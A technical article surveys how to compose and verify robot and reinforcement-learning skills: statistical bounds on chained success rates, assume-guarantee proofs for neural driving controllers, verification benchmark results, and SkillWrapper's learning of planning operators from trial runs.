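A skill's measured success rate can be reused when the skill appears in another task. To test this, Neary and colleagues arranged six rooms into four labyrinths, each with a target of 0.95. They gave each policy the ball's position relative to the start of the current room rather than the start of the labyrinth, so that the policy would behave the same way wherever its room was.

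The first labyrinth required three skills and 150,000 training steps. In the second, the program reused two of these skills and calculated a target for the one new skill the system had to train. By the fourth labyrinth, the system had every skill it needed. Before the agent had taken a step there, the program chose a route and predicted that it would meet the target.

This is the clearest practical gain from testing skills separately, but it depends on the rooms being identical. In a simulator, a copied room has exactly the same walls and physics. A robot that has learned to cross one real kitchen may be less reliable in the next, because the two kitchens may differ.

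### How much 300 test runs can establish

A skill that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has a measured rate of 0.99, but its true rate may be lower. Neary and colleagues mention that Hoeffding's inequality could supply a range for it. For *n* independent runs, the inequality limits the probability that the measured rate exceeds the true rate by *ε* or more:

P(measured rate − true rate ≥ *ε*) ≤ e^(−2*nε*²)

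To be 95% confident about a chain of five skills, we can require 99% confidence for each one, since five error probabilities of at most 1% add up to at most 5%. With *n* = 300, this gives *ε* ≈ 0.088. Each skill's true rate is then at least 0.902, and the product of the five lower bounds is only 0.598.

Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious here because it holds for any results between 0 and 1 and does not account for how little the results vary when nearly every run succeeds. An exact binomial bound uses the fact that each run either succeeds or fails. It is the true success rate at which 297 or more successes in 300 runs would have a probability of only 1%. That rate is 0.967, which gives a bound of 0.845 for the chain.

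| Success rate of a five-skill chain | 3 failures in 300 runs of each skill | No failures in 300 runs of each skill |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the measured rates as exact | 0.951 | 1.000 |
| Exact binomial lower bound, 95% confidence | 0.845 | 0.926 |
| Hoeffding lower bound, 95% confidence | 0.598 | 0.632 |

By this method, 1,500 runs without a failure, 300 for each skill, would not be enough to establish a rate of 0.95 for the chain. That would take 449 runs of each skill without a failure, or about 650 with one failure each. If a skill's true rate is 0.99, just above the required 0.9898, it would take more than a million runs to show that it exceeds the requirement. A team that wants to demonstrate 0.95 for the chain by testing the skills separately therefore has to train them well beyond the required rate.

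The loop also gives each skill several chances to pass. A skill with a true success rate of 0.98 has about a 15% chance of succeeding in at least 297 of 300 runs. If its true rate stayed the same through ten rounds of training and testing, it would have an 80% chance of passing at least once. The system would then stop training it and keep the lucky result. A chain of five such skills would succeed with probability 0.904, not the 0.951 calculated from a rate of 0.99 per skill. A fresh set of test runs after training would remove this bias.

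Testing the whole chain gives a tighter bound for the same effort. If 285 of 300 complete runs succeeded, the exact lower bound would be about 0.924, and the agent would have made roughly as many skill runs as in 300 separate tests of each skill. Neary and colleagues also measured the whole system in the basic labyrinth, and the results closely matched the model's predictions. Such a measurement is good evidence for that labyrinth but does not apply to a new arrangement of the rooms.

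### Detecting the end of a skill and recovering from failure

The calculation assumes that a skill stops as soon as it reaches its exit set. This is easy to arrange when the agent knows its exact position, but a camera image may not show whether the agent has arrived. For the camera-only experiment, Neary and colleagues therefore assumed that some mechanism would end each skill at the right moment. A real robot needs a detector, and the calculation has to include the detector's errors. If each of five skills succeeds with probability 0.99, and a detector recognises each success with probability 0.99, the chain completes without an error with probability 0.904.

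A correct detector can still check the wrong condition. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) describes skills that end as intended, but in states from which the next skill cannot run. The fix was a stricter completion check for a movement skill, which requires the target object to be within arm's reach, not just visible. In Neary and colleagues' terms, this shrinks the exit set until it fits inside the next skill's entry set.

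The high-level model also treats every failure as final. This is accurate for lava but too pessimistic for a robot that misses a cup and can try again. A grasp that works 90% of the time succeeds 99% of the time if the robot gets a second, equally good attempt. The bound remains valid, but it may lead the program to reject a plan that would have worked.

The labyrinth model's single failure state is too coarse for assessing safety. It covers both an agent that runs out of time in a corridor and one that falls into lava. Two routes with a success rate of 0.95 can therefore look equally good even if failure is harmless on one and destroys the robot on the other. ONERA's take-off contract distinguishes such failures. A designer could add several failure states to the labyrinth model, but would then need a separate probability for each.

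*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to handle an agent leaving a room through the wrong door. The system has a separate policy for each exit from each room, and after such an error the coordinator chooses a new policy for the room where the agent has ended up.

### The worst starting state

The theorem and the experiments differ most in where the skills start. The theorem needs a success rate that holds from the worst state in the entry set, but the tests drew starting states uniformly from that set and so measured an average. Suppose a skill always succeeds from nine of the ten states in its entry set, but only 90% of the time from the tenth. Its average success rate is 0.99, but if the previous skill nearly always ends in the tenth state, its rate in use is close to 0.90. A chain of five such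 skills would have a success rate of 0.59 if each always started from its worst state, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.951. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because the average is 0.99.

In the basic labyrinth, a team could test every entry state separately. The continuous version has infinitely many entry states, and Neary and colleagues acknowledge that sampling them gives "only rough estimates" of the lower bound. They argue that the estimates were good enough for choosing which skills to train and which route to take. The results support that claim, but the estimates are weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

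Starting states matter much more in some systems than in others. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, each skill's success rate in the chain was within 0.03 of its rate when tested alone, so the starting states mattered little. The chain's success rate of 0.858 equals the product of the rates for reaching, grasping and lifting, 0.956 × 0.912 × 0.985, but only because each rate counts just the runs in which the earlier skills had succeeded. By contrast, *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) reports three-skill chains that succeeded in only 7.6% of runs. The skills averaged 79% from their usual starting states, which would predict about 49% for a chain of three if starting states made no difference.

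One response is to adjust the regions where skills start and end. AutoSpec, the program presented in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025), starts from a designer's rough regions and changes them when a skill performs poorly. It first shrinks the goal region to the part that the policy has reached and excludes areas where runs became unsafe. If that does not help, it tries adding a waypoint, then removing starting states from which the policy failed, and finally looking for another path. In a nine-room example, the region between two skills included a trap that the agent could not escape, and AutoSpec cut it out. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the adjusted task also satisfies the original one. They do not prove that the adjusted task is easier for every skill. Each region is the goal of one skill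 and the start of the next, so removing bad starting states leaves the earlier skill a smaller goal.

Delgrange and colleagues instead use a probability distribution to describe how the agent enters each room. This suits rooms with moving obstacles, where the agent may always come through the same door but find the obstacles in different places. For each room, their method learns a policy together with a compact model. It also gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which bounds, with a chosen confidence, how far the model's predictions can be from the true values. They then extend the guarantee to the coordinator's whole plan. In a grid world and in the video game *Doom*, the observed success rates were close to the predicted ones.

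The distribution of starting states depends on the coordinator, because a different route can bring the agent into a room under different conditions. An earlier version of the work, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), estimates the distribution with a coordinator that chooses at random, so that the guarantees for the rooms can be reused with other plans. This estimate would be least reliable for a plan that often produces conditions that were rare under random choices. A proof about the policy's neural network could cover all the starting states, but it would need a mathematical model of how the agent moves.

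## Proving driving skills safe one at a time

Tests only sample a skill's starting states, so they can miss the worst one. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) instead proves that each driving skill of a simulated race car works from every state in its precondition. It combines these proofs to cover every track built from five kinds of segment, including tracks the car had never driven. The method needs the weights of every neural network and a mathematical model of the car, so it does not work for black-box skills.

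### Joining two proofs

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to join proofs about the parts of a system. Each proof shows that a part ensures its guarantee if its assumption holds. For skills that run one after another, the assumption is the precondition, and the guarantee is the postcondition plus any condition that must stay true during the run, such as not touching a wall. To join the proofs for two consecutive skills, engineers must also show that the first skill's guarantee implies the second skill's assumption.

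Suppose a car leaves a motorway and then has to stop at a line. Engineers prove that the exit skill always ends 30 metres before the line at 60 km/h or less. They also prove that the stopping skill, which brakes at 4 m/s², stops the car in time if it starts 30 metres away at 50 km/h or less. Both proofs are sound, but together they don't guarantee that the car stops in time. A car that brakes at rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is about 24 metres from 50 km/h and 35 metres from 60 km/h. If the exit skill ends at 60 km/h, the car overshoots the line by almost five metres.

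The two skills are not composable in Neary and colleagues' terms, because the first may end at speeds that the second skill's proof does not cover. Test drives could easily miss this. The car can actually stop in time from any speed up to about 56 km/h, so if the exit skill usually ends near 50 km/h, nearly every test will succeed.

### Computing every state the car can reach

To prove a guarantee for a neural network that steers a car, Ivanov and colleagues used reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verification software, describes the basic step. Let π be the controller and *f* the model of how the machine moves, so that the state after *x* is

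*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*))

Given a set of states *X*ₜ, the program computes a set *X*ₜ₊₁ that contains *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*ₜ. It repeats this step until the end of the run. If none of the sets overlaps a wall, no run that starts in the first set can hit a wall.

The exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the program encloses them in simpler, slightly larger shapes, such as boxes. A proof remains valid because the true states are always inside the boxes. But if a box overlaps a wall, the result is inconclusive, because the car may still be safe.

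The excess can grow quickly. Suppose each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees about its centre, and the program encloses the result in an upright square. The new square is √2 times as wide as the old one. After eight steps the true states are back where they began, but the computed square is 16 times its original width. Dividing the starting square into small pieces reduces the excess, since each piece grows in proportion to its own width, but the program must repeat the calculation for every piece.

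Long runs are therefore much harder to verify than short ones. Dividing a drive into skills helps because the calculation can restart from a small, known set when each skill begins.

### Five kinds of track segment

The car is a model of the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its track is 1.5 metres wide and has straights and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, and a neural network sets the steering ten times a second. Ivanov and colleagues trained one network for the 90-degree right turn and another for the 120-degree right turn. For left turns, the car uses the same networks with the measurements and steering mirrored. On straights, it uses the 90-degree network.

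For each kind of segment, the proof must show that the car gets from every state in the precondition to the postcondition without touching a wall. A separate check shows that the postcondition of each segment lies inside the precondition of any segment that could follow. As in the labyrinth, each skill then ends where the next can start. Here, however, the guarantee does not weaken with each added skill, so it covers a track of any length.

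A program searched for preconditions and postconditions by simulating runs from random states. It enlarged a region whenever a run ended outside it, and the search failed if that meant including a state from which the car crashed. Since any segment can follow any other, all five kinds have the same precondition. The car must be in an 8-centimetre band near the middle of the track and no more than 24 centimetres into the segment. Its heading must be within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, and its speed must be 2.4 metres per second.

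Each steering network has to bring the car back into this narrow range after every turn. The researchers needed three or four attempts with different rewards to get networks they could verify. The proof also leaves out many harmless situations. For example, a car that starts from rest is outside the precondition even if it would drive well.

Straights required a different argument because they can have any length above a minimum. The researchers proved that the car reaches a certain set of headings and positions across the track, and then always returns to that set after a number of steps. In between, it moves forward and stays within a slightly wider corridor. Repeating this argument covers a straight of any length.

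### Detecting the current segment

The car has no map. It uses a laser scanner with a five-metre range to measure the distance to the nearest wall in 21 directions. Six small neural networks act as the coordinator. One identifies the kind of segment the car is entering, and each of the other five detects when the car has left one particular kind. At every step, the coordinator runs the exit detector for the current segment. When it detects an exit, the first network runs again.

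This arrangement also lets the coordinator correct its mistakes. If it misidentifies a straight as a left turn, the exit detector for left turns should report at the next step that the car is not in a left turn. Some mistakes are unavoidable because a sharp turn looks like a straight until its corner comes within range. In simulated laps on three tracks, Ivanov and colleagues found that the coordinator was sometimes wrong when the car was far from a turn, but switched to the correct steering network in time.

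The proof covers the coordinator and the steering networks together, including runs in which the coordinator mistakenly keeps the wrong steering network active for a while. If the researchers had verified each steering network only for its own kind of segment, the proof would not have covered those runs.

### The cost of the proofs

Because the coordinator runs ten times a second, the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before a switch. To cover this range, Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting positions for each turn into 1,000 squares, each five millimetres wide. Verifying one square took 6 to 7 hours on average for the 90-degree turns and 11 to 12 hours for the 120-degree turns, though some squares took more than 60 hours. All four turns required about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine if each square used one core. When they ignored the switching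 delay, the total fell to about 200 hours.

Only about 5% of the time went on the neural networks. Much of the difficulty came from the laser scanner. If a ray could hit either of two walls, depending on where in the computed set the car was, the program had to follow both possibilities separately. Verifying the 90-degree right turn took less than two hours in total with the car's exact position as input, compared with 5,800 hours with laser measurements.

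The laser model was already much simpler than the real scanner, which has 1,081 rays, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of rays. The model also treats every measurement as exact and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways, so the proof would not necessarily hold for a real car on a dusty floor.

### One network for the whole track

Ivanov and colleagues also trained single networks to drive a complete track. These had up to 256 neurons in each of two layers, compared with 64 in the separate steering networks, but none completed a lap safely. The researchers acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked. The separate networks also benefited from a coordinator that the researchers had already trained.

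Another, more general reason to divide driving between several networks is that a single network may respond badly when a small change in the situation calls for a different action. *Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car should go if the gap is long enough and wait if it is slightly shorter. A typical neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so between these two situations it may give an intermediate command, such as rolling slowly into the junction. Training can make the change more abrupt, but the reachable sets then become harder to compute.

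Liu and colleagues therefore use one network to choose between stopping, yielding and proceeding, and a separate network to carry out each choice. This removes the need for an intermediate command, but near the boundary between choices the computed set can contain states that lead to different choices, and the proof has to cover each one.

### Skill graphs for keeping a safe distance

Assume-guarantee reasoning also applies to skills that depend on one another and run at the same time. Knüppel, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Skill-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to an unmanned vehicle that drives on the hard shoulder and must stay at least 10 metres behind a leading vehicle. They arranged its skills in a graph, with sensors, brakes and other basic parts at the bottom and "keep distance to leading vehicle" near the top. Each skill's assumption combines the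 guarantees of the skills directly below it.

The skill that controls speed, for example, depends on an acceleration skill that never exceeds 4 m/s² and a braking skill that can provide at least 5 m/s². The researchers used these two guarantees to prove that the vehicle never exceeds 2.7 m/s. The distance skill then assumes this limit, because without it there would be no bound on how early the skill has to brake. At 2.7 m/s, a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² stops within about 73 cm, plus the distance it covers before it reacts.

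Guarantees can also pass through several levels. If a skill makes no new guarantee about a variable, the skills above it can still rely on the guarantee from below.

The proofs use a hybrid program, which combines a control algorithm with equations for continuous motion. For each skill, the researchers have to prove

assumption → [program] guarantee

The brackets mean that the guarantee holds after every run of the program. In the speed skill, the algorithm allows acceleration only if the speed is below the limit by at least 4 m/s² multiplied by the longest time between two decisions. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle may accelerate only at speeds up to 2.3 m/s, so it cannot exceed the limit of 2.7 m/s before the next decision. The same reasoning applies after any number of decisions, so the proof covers runs of any length, whereas reachability analysis usually covers only a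 fixed number of steps.

Knüppel and colleagues proved guarantees for four skills: controlling speed, controlling sideways movement, following the hard shoulder and keeping the distance. Their control algorithms are written by hand, and the proofs don't cover the perception skills. One perception skill has to estimate the vehicle's speed to within 0.03 metres per second, but the published program for the speed skill uses the true speed. If the vehicle used an estimate that was 0.03 too low, it could reach 2.73 metres per second, slightly over the proved limit. A larger safety margin would fix this, but the example shows that a mismatch can remain between a lower skill's guarantee and a higher skill's proof.

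The researchers built one graph for keeping distance and another for following the hard shoulder, then combined them. The combined graph is valid if both original graphs are valid and the assumptions of every skill can still be true together. This check is necessary because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove any guarantee. If one graph assumed a speed above 3 metres per second and the other a speed below 2.7, a proof from both assumptions would not apply to any real vehicle.

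Reusing the proofs reduced the total from 69,093 steps to 32,662, or by about 53%. The larger figure counts the same skill proofs again for each graph and for their combination, so the reduction depends on how often a team reuses its skills. The theorem prover verified three of the four skills automatically, but the combined model without separate skills required human help.

### How large a controller could be verified in 2025 and 2026

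Many robot policies are far larger than the race car's steering networks, with millions of weights or more. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from an annual comparison of verification programs, shows how far proofs had progressed by July 2026. It describes twelve test problems, the same as in 2025, in which a neural network controls a simulated machine. The table gives results for CORA, one of the four programs that took part.

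| Task | State variables | Controller network | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Proof in 3 seconds |
| Drive a simple vehicle to a goal | 4 | 1 layer of 500 neurons | Proof in 8 seconds |
| Bring a quadrotor drone to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | Proof in 33 seconds |
| Avoid an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 neurons | Proof in 412 seconds |
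| Avoid an obstacle, training on sets of states | 4 | 2 layers of 64 neurons | Proof in 2 seconds |
| Dock a spacecraft | 4 | 2 layers of 256 neurons | Inconclusive after 95 seconds |

The drone's controller has about 9,300 weights. The proofs in the table cover runs of five to ten seconds, and most start from small regions. For another task, balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after the researchers reduced the starting region to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of its volume.

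Simulated runs of the docking task looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues write that the computed set "explodes over time". The network is the largest in the table, but its size may not be the only cause, because the spacecraft can start anywhere in a square 36 metres wide and the run lasts 40 seconds.

Results also depend on how the model treats time. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six programs on versions of these problems in which time advances in fixed steps. Their own program, CLIPPER, produced results for 10 of the 12 cases, more than any other program, and proved the requirement in six of the eight cases where it holds. None of the programs could verify the drone, although CORA had verified the continuous-time version. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that scalability "remains the central obstacle".

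The programs are improving, though. CLIPPER verified the car-following task in half a second, while an older program, OVERTVerify, took 111 seconds. CLIPPER uses graphics processors and divides a set further only where the computed bounds are too loose. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward calculations from the starting states with backward calculations, which can shorten the stretch each must cover.

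Training can help even more. In the obstacle task, CORA verified a network trained on whole sets of states about 180 times as fast as a network of the same size trained on single points. A team that plans to verify a skill can therefore make the proof much easier through the way it trains the skill. Large policies, especially those that use camera images, are still too hard to verify.

### Assumptions about perception

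A simple formula relates the car's position to the distance a laser ray measures. A camera image also depends on light, shadows, dirt on the lens and many other details of the scene, and nobody has a complete mathematical model of these. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore left the camera and its neural network out of the proof. They calculated what conditions the network's outputs must meet for the rest of the system to stay safe.

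Their example is an aircraft that taxis along the centre line of a taxiway. A network with 24 layers estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The researchers first checked that the system was safe with perfect estimates. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and used a program to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to an accident. Ruling out only those sequences gives the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the aircraft safe.

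The assumption permits many harmless errors. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, the network may underestimate the distance, as long as the controller still turns left. The assumption is easier to satisfy than a requirement that every estimate be accurate, and it gives engineers a precise condition to test.

The program took only 82 seconds to calculate the assumption, even for a network with 303 possible outputs. The researchers could not prove that the network satisfies the assumption, so they proposed a monitor that checks its outputs while the aircraft is moving. Because the monitor cannot observe the aircraft's true position, it has to reject some sequences that would have been harmless. For both versions of the network examined, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the taxiing time increased, so the aircraft would need a safe response,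 such as stopping, and would eventually have to use it. The guarantee also comes from a simplified model, whose coarsest version has only three positions across the taxiway and three headings.

### An autopilot that is safe by design

In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) design an autopilot that doesn't use a large control network, so they don't have to verify one. The autopilot has a separate policy for each of three situations: following a road, merging with other traffic and crossing a junction. Each policy limits the car's speed while there is a risk of conflict, then accelerates out of the situation. The autopilot's predictions require only simple functions for how quickly vehicles can brake and accelerate.

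Bozga and Sifakis prove that a whole journey is safe if the policy for each situation is safe and the changes between situations meet certain conditions. Suppose a junction comes into view 40 metres ahead. If the car needs 50 metres to stop, even a perfect policy for crossing junctions may start too late. The policy for following the road therefore has to keep the speed low enough for the next policy to handle whatever might come into view, just as the exit skill in the motorway example has to slow the car enough for the stopping skill.

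This approach can cover far more traffic situations than the race-car proof because it doesn't have to compute reachable sets for a neural network. But Bozga and Sifakis assume that a separate perception module supplies a correct map with the positions and speeds of nearby obstacles, and that other road users obey the traffic rules. The proof no longer applies if the module misses a parked lorry or another driver runs a red light.

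## Learning what a black-box skill requires and achieves: SkillWrapper

The race car's designers could search for preconditions because they had a mathematical model of the car. A team with a trained grasping policy usually has no such model, and the policy comes without the lists of preconditions and effects that a planner needs. An engineer can write these lists by hand, as some teams do for VLA skills, but may not know what the policy depends on. SkillWrapper (November 2025, since revised) learns the lists from trial runs, along with the predicates they use.

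### Which symbols a planner needs

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, showed that a robot's skills determine which symbols its planner needs. The planner must check whether the robot can run a given sequence of skills. Let *X*₀ be the set of states the robot might be in now, and *I*₁ the start set of the first skill, meaning the states from which that skill can run. The sequence can begin if *X*₀ ⊆ *I*₁. The first skill then leads to a set *X*₁ of possible end states, which must lie inside the start set of the second skill, and the same check applies to each later skill. The planner therefore needs symbols for start sets and for sets of end states. It does not need a symbol for a cupboard's colour unless the colour affects where some skill can start or end.

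The simplest case is a skill that ends in the same set of states wherever it started. With five such skills, the planner needs only a yes-or-no answer for each of the 25 ordered pairs on whether the second skill can always start where the first one ends. Neary and colleagues used the same comparison of end states and start states to design skills that fit together. Most household skills are more complicated because they change a few things and leave the rest alone. Driving to the table, for example, changes the robot's position but leaves the cup in its gripper. Konidaris and colleagues also covered skills like these, which change only some state variables. In a probabilistic version, the planner can calculate how likely a plan is to run to its end.

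*Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (Wang, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) addresses the narrower question of how to choose a skill's numerical settings, such as the path of a cup during pouring. It uses Gaussian processes, which estimate the outcome at untested settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. This suits real robots, where every trial takes time and effort, but someone has to specify the desired effect in advance.

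The symbols in *From Skills to Symbols* are classifiers and probability distributions over sensor readings. They have no names, and a person cannot easily use them to give the robot a goal. SkillWrapper produces predicates, each with a name and a one-sentence meaning such as "the plate's upper surface has visible food traces".

### From trial runs to planning operators

SkillWrapper starts with a list of skills and the types of object each one accepts, but no predicates. It then cycles through trying skills, inventing predicates and building planning operators. A planning operator is the planner's description of a skill and consists of the lists Pre, Add and Del.

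A large pretrained model (GPT-5 in the experiments) proposes five sequences of at least 15 skills each for the robot to try. The model is told to violate preconditions occasionally, because the system needs failures to learn what a skill requires. A program then scores the sequences on two measures. The first favours pairs of consecutive skills that the robot has rarely tried, and the second favours a particular mix of runs that the current operators predict will succeed and runs that they predict will fail. The robot runs a sequence that does well on both measures, and the system records an image before and after each skill and whether the skill succeeded.

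Two kinds of conflict in these records show that a predicate is missing. In one, a skill succeeded once and failed once, although its learned preconditions held both times. In the other, a failed run produced the same change in the known predicates as a successful run. For instance, if no predicate records whether there is peanut butter on the bread, a successful attempt to spread it looks the same as a failed one.

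GPT-5 then compares the images from the two runs and proposes one new predicate, which must describe something visible and involve at most two objects. The instructions rule out vague properties such as "is graspable" and anything about the robot's reach. SkillWrapper rebuilds the operators with the candidate included and measures the share of recorded runs they classify correctly. It keeps the candidate if that share is above a threshold, 60% in simulation and 50% on the real robots. This test is lenient, but the search continues as long as conflicts remain.

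To build the operators, SkillWrapper groups a skill's successful runs by their effects, after replacing the names of particular objects with variables. Picking up a bottle from a table and picking up an apple from a table then count as the same kind of event. The precondition for a group is whatever was true at the start of every run in it:

Pre = *s*₁ ∩ *s*₂ ∩ … ∩ *s*ₙ

Here *s*ᵢ is the set of relevant predicates, including negated ones, that held at the start of run *i*. With few runs, conditions that held only by coincidence can remain in the intersection. If the plate happened to be clean every time the robot picked up the teapot, a clean plate may become a requirement for picking up teapots. More varied runs remove such conditions.

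### A plan that looks valid and fails

Suppose a bun lies on top of some lettuce, and the robot has to put the lettuce on an empty cutting board. At this stage, the learned operator for picking up an object *x* is

Pre = {the hand is empty}, Add = {the robot holds *x*}, Del = {the hand is empty}

Placing *x* on the board requires the robot to be holding *x* and the board to be free. The robot's hand is empty and the board is free, so the planner returns a plan to pick up the lettuce and then place it on the board. Every precondition holds in the predicted states, and the last state satisfies the goal. But the pick fails because the bun is in the way. The predicates have not changed, so planning again returns the same plan.

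SkillWrapper can learn from this failure because it conflicts with an earlier run in which the robot picked up uncovered lettuce, and the images show the difference. GPT-5 can propose the predicate "nothing rests on top of *x*", which was true at the start of every successful pick and so becomes a precondition. Because the robot must now uncover the lettuce first, the planner finds a four-step plan in which the robot picks up the bun, puts it down elsewhere, picks up the lettuce and places it on the board.

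This example is based on a real failure in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen. The researchers gave one comparison system the simulator's eight built-in predicates, which can describe every state of the kitchen, along with their true values. The set had no predicate for a clear top surface, and the planner often tried to take objects from the bottom of a stack. The other predicates do determine whether an object is clear, because an object is clear if no other object is on it. However, a simple list of preconditions cannot express that condition without a separate predicate for it. A set of predicates can therefore describe every state and still be poorly suited to planning.

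### What the soundness and completeness results promise

A model of the skills is correct if each skill's preconditions hold in exactly the states from which that skill succeeds, and its predicted results match exactly the states in which its successful runs end. The model is sound if every plan that is valid under it works as predicted, and complete if it contains a plan for every goal that some sequence of the robot's skills can reach.

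SkillWrapper proves that any correct model its method learns is sound and complete. The soundness result excludes plans that pass through a state where two operators for the same skill apply but predict different effects. Neither result establishes that the robot will ever learn a correct model.

A second theorem shows that once no conflicts remain, the model matches every success and failure recorded in the robot's runs so far. This assumes that GPT-5 eventually proposes a predicate to resolve each conflict. The theorem doesn't cover future runs, which can still contradict the model.

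A third theorem concerns new runs. Suppose the robot collects *K* episodes, each a series of skill runs, and learns a model that agrees with all of them. If |*H*| is the number of different models the method could have learned, then in the theorem's simplest form

P(the average error exceeds ε) ≤ |*H*| e^(−*K*ε)

If there were a million possible models, 337 episodes would be enough for 95% confidence that the error is at most 5%. The actual number of possible models is far larger. For one robot experiment with five skills, five objects and six learned predicates, the paper's upper limit on |*H*| leads to a requirement of more than 10^75 episodes. That limit is very loose, and a tighter one might greatly reduce the requirement. As it stands, the theorem shows that the error approaches zero with unlimited data but gives no useful guarantee for an experiment of realistic size.

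The error in the theorem is also an average over the robot's exploration runs. As in the labyrinth tests, a planner may later send the robot into states that were rare in those runs.

The theory also assumes that the skills are deterministic, that the images show everything relevant and, for the third theorem, that the predicate labels are correct. A grasping policy that succeeds 90% of the time breaks the first assumption because it can succeed and then fail from the same state. SkillWrapper would then look for a visible difference that does not exist. A locked cupboard breaks the second assumption if the lock is inside the door. SkillWrapper's operators also lack the success probabilities that Neary and colleagues' calculation needs.

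### Results in a simulated kitchen and on two robots

In Robotouille, the robot could pick, place, stack, cut and cook. The evaluation used 20 easy problems with solutions of up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones with solutions of up to 15 steps, and 10 impossible ones, for which the correct response was to return no plan. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| Method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
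|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without scoring the proposed sequences | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| Simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| Model chooses each action directly from images | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| Predicates proposed in batches, without looking for conflicts | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with random trial runs | 4% | 0% | 100% |

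The largest differences are on the hard problems. Looking for conflicts matters more than using a powerful model, since the same model proposed the predicates in the batch version, which produced so many that the operators filled up with unnecessary conditions. The last column is easy to misread because, with random trial runs, the robot rarely got as far as cooking or cutting, so the planner had too few operators and could solve almost no problems, possible or not.

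Each method could try several plans per problem, apparently up to ten. The published averages are consistent with counting each unsolved problem as ten attempts. If they were calculated that way, SkillWrapper's first plan worked for nearly all the problems it solved, and further attempts rarely succeeded when the first failed.

The researchers trace part of the gap between SkillWrapper and the expert to one extra predicate, "on the cutting board", which divided the successful runs into groups too small to eliminate accidental conditions. Too many predicates can therefore rule out plans that would work, unless the robot collects more data. One published set of learned operators lacks this predicate, and its cutting operator accepts food on any work station, including the stove, whereas the expert's operator requires the cutting board. Having too few predicates can thus allow plans that fail.

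The first test on a real robot used a single Franka arm with a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge. SkillWrapper learned in three small settings, each with some of the objects and fewer than ten possible combinations of predicate values. It solved about three quarters of the problems in these settings, compared with two thirds for the expert's operators. The researchers then put all five objects together, which gave 34 combinations. Without learning anything new, SkillWrapper needed an average of 4.0 attempts per problem, compared with 5.3 for the expert's operators.

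On impossible problems, the planner correctly returned no plan in 10 of 15 cases with SkillWrapper's operators and in 7 of 15 with the expert's. In the other five SkillWrapper cases, it found a plan for a goal the robot could not reach, which a sound model with correct labels would have ruled out. The samples are small, with three runs on five problems of each kind.

The second robot had two arms and six skills for opening a jar of peanut butter, scooping some out with a knife and spreading it on bread. Mistakes were often permanent, because the robot could not pick up a dropped knife or put the jar down. SkillWrapper still outperformed all the comparison methods within five rounds of learning.

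The robots' skills used motion planning and replayed recorded trajectories rather than learned policies, so they behaved more predictably than a neural network reacting to camera images. SkillWrapper treated the skills as black boxes, using no information about how they worked internally, but the experiments do not show how well the method works with skills that fail at random. Running it took about 9,300 calls to GPT-5, which cost only $97 in total.

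### Skills that report their own progress

SkillWrapper compares images from before and after a skill, so it has no information about what happens in between. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* describes Predicate-Action Skills (PACTS), policies that estimate their effects while they run. For each upcoming step, the policy outputs a belief between 0 and 1 for every predicate, and the system treats a predicate as true if its belief is above 0.5. After a few movements, the robot takes a new image and generates new movements and beliefs.

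Many policies of this kind start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of movements. PACTS refines the beliefs in the same process, so that they match the movements. If a block could go round either side of an obstacle, the beliefs should describe the side that the movements take it, which is information a separate classifier doesn't have.

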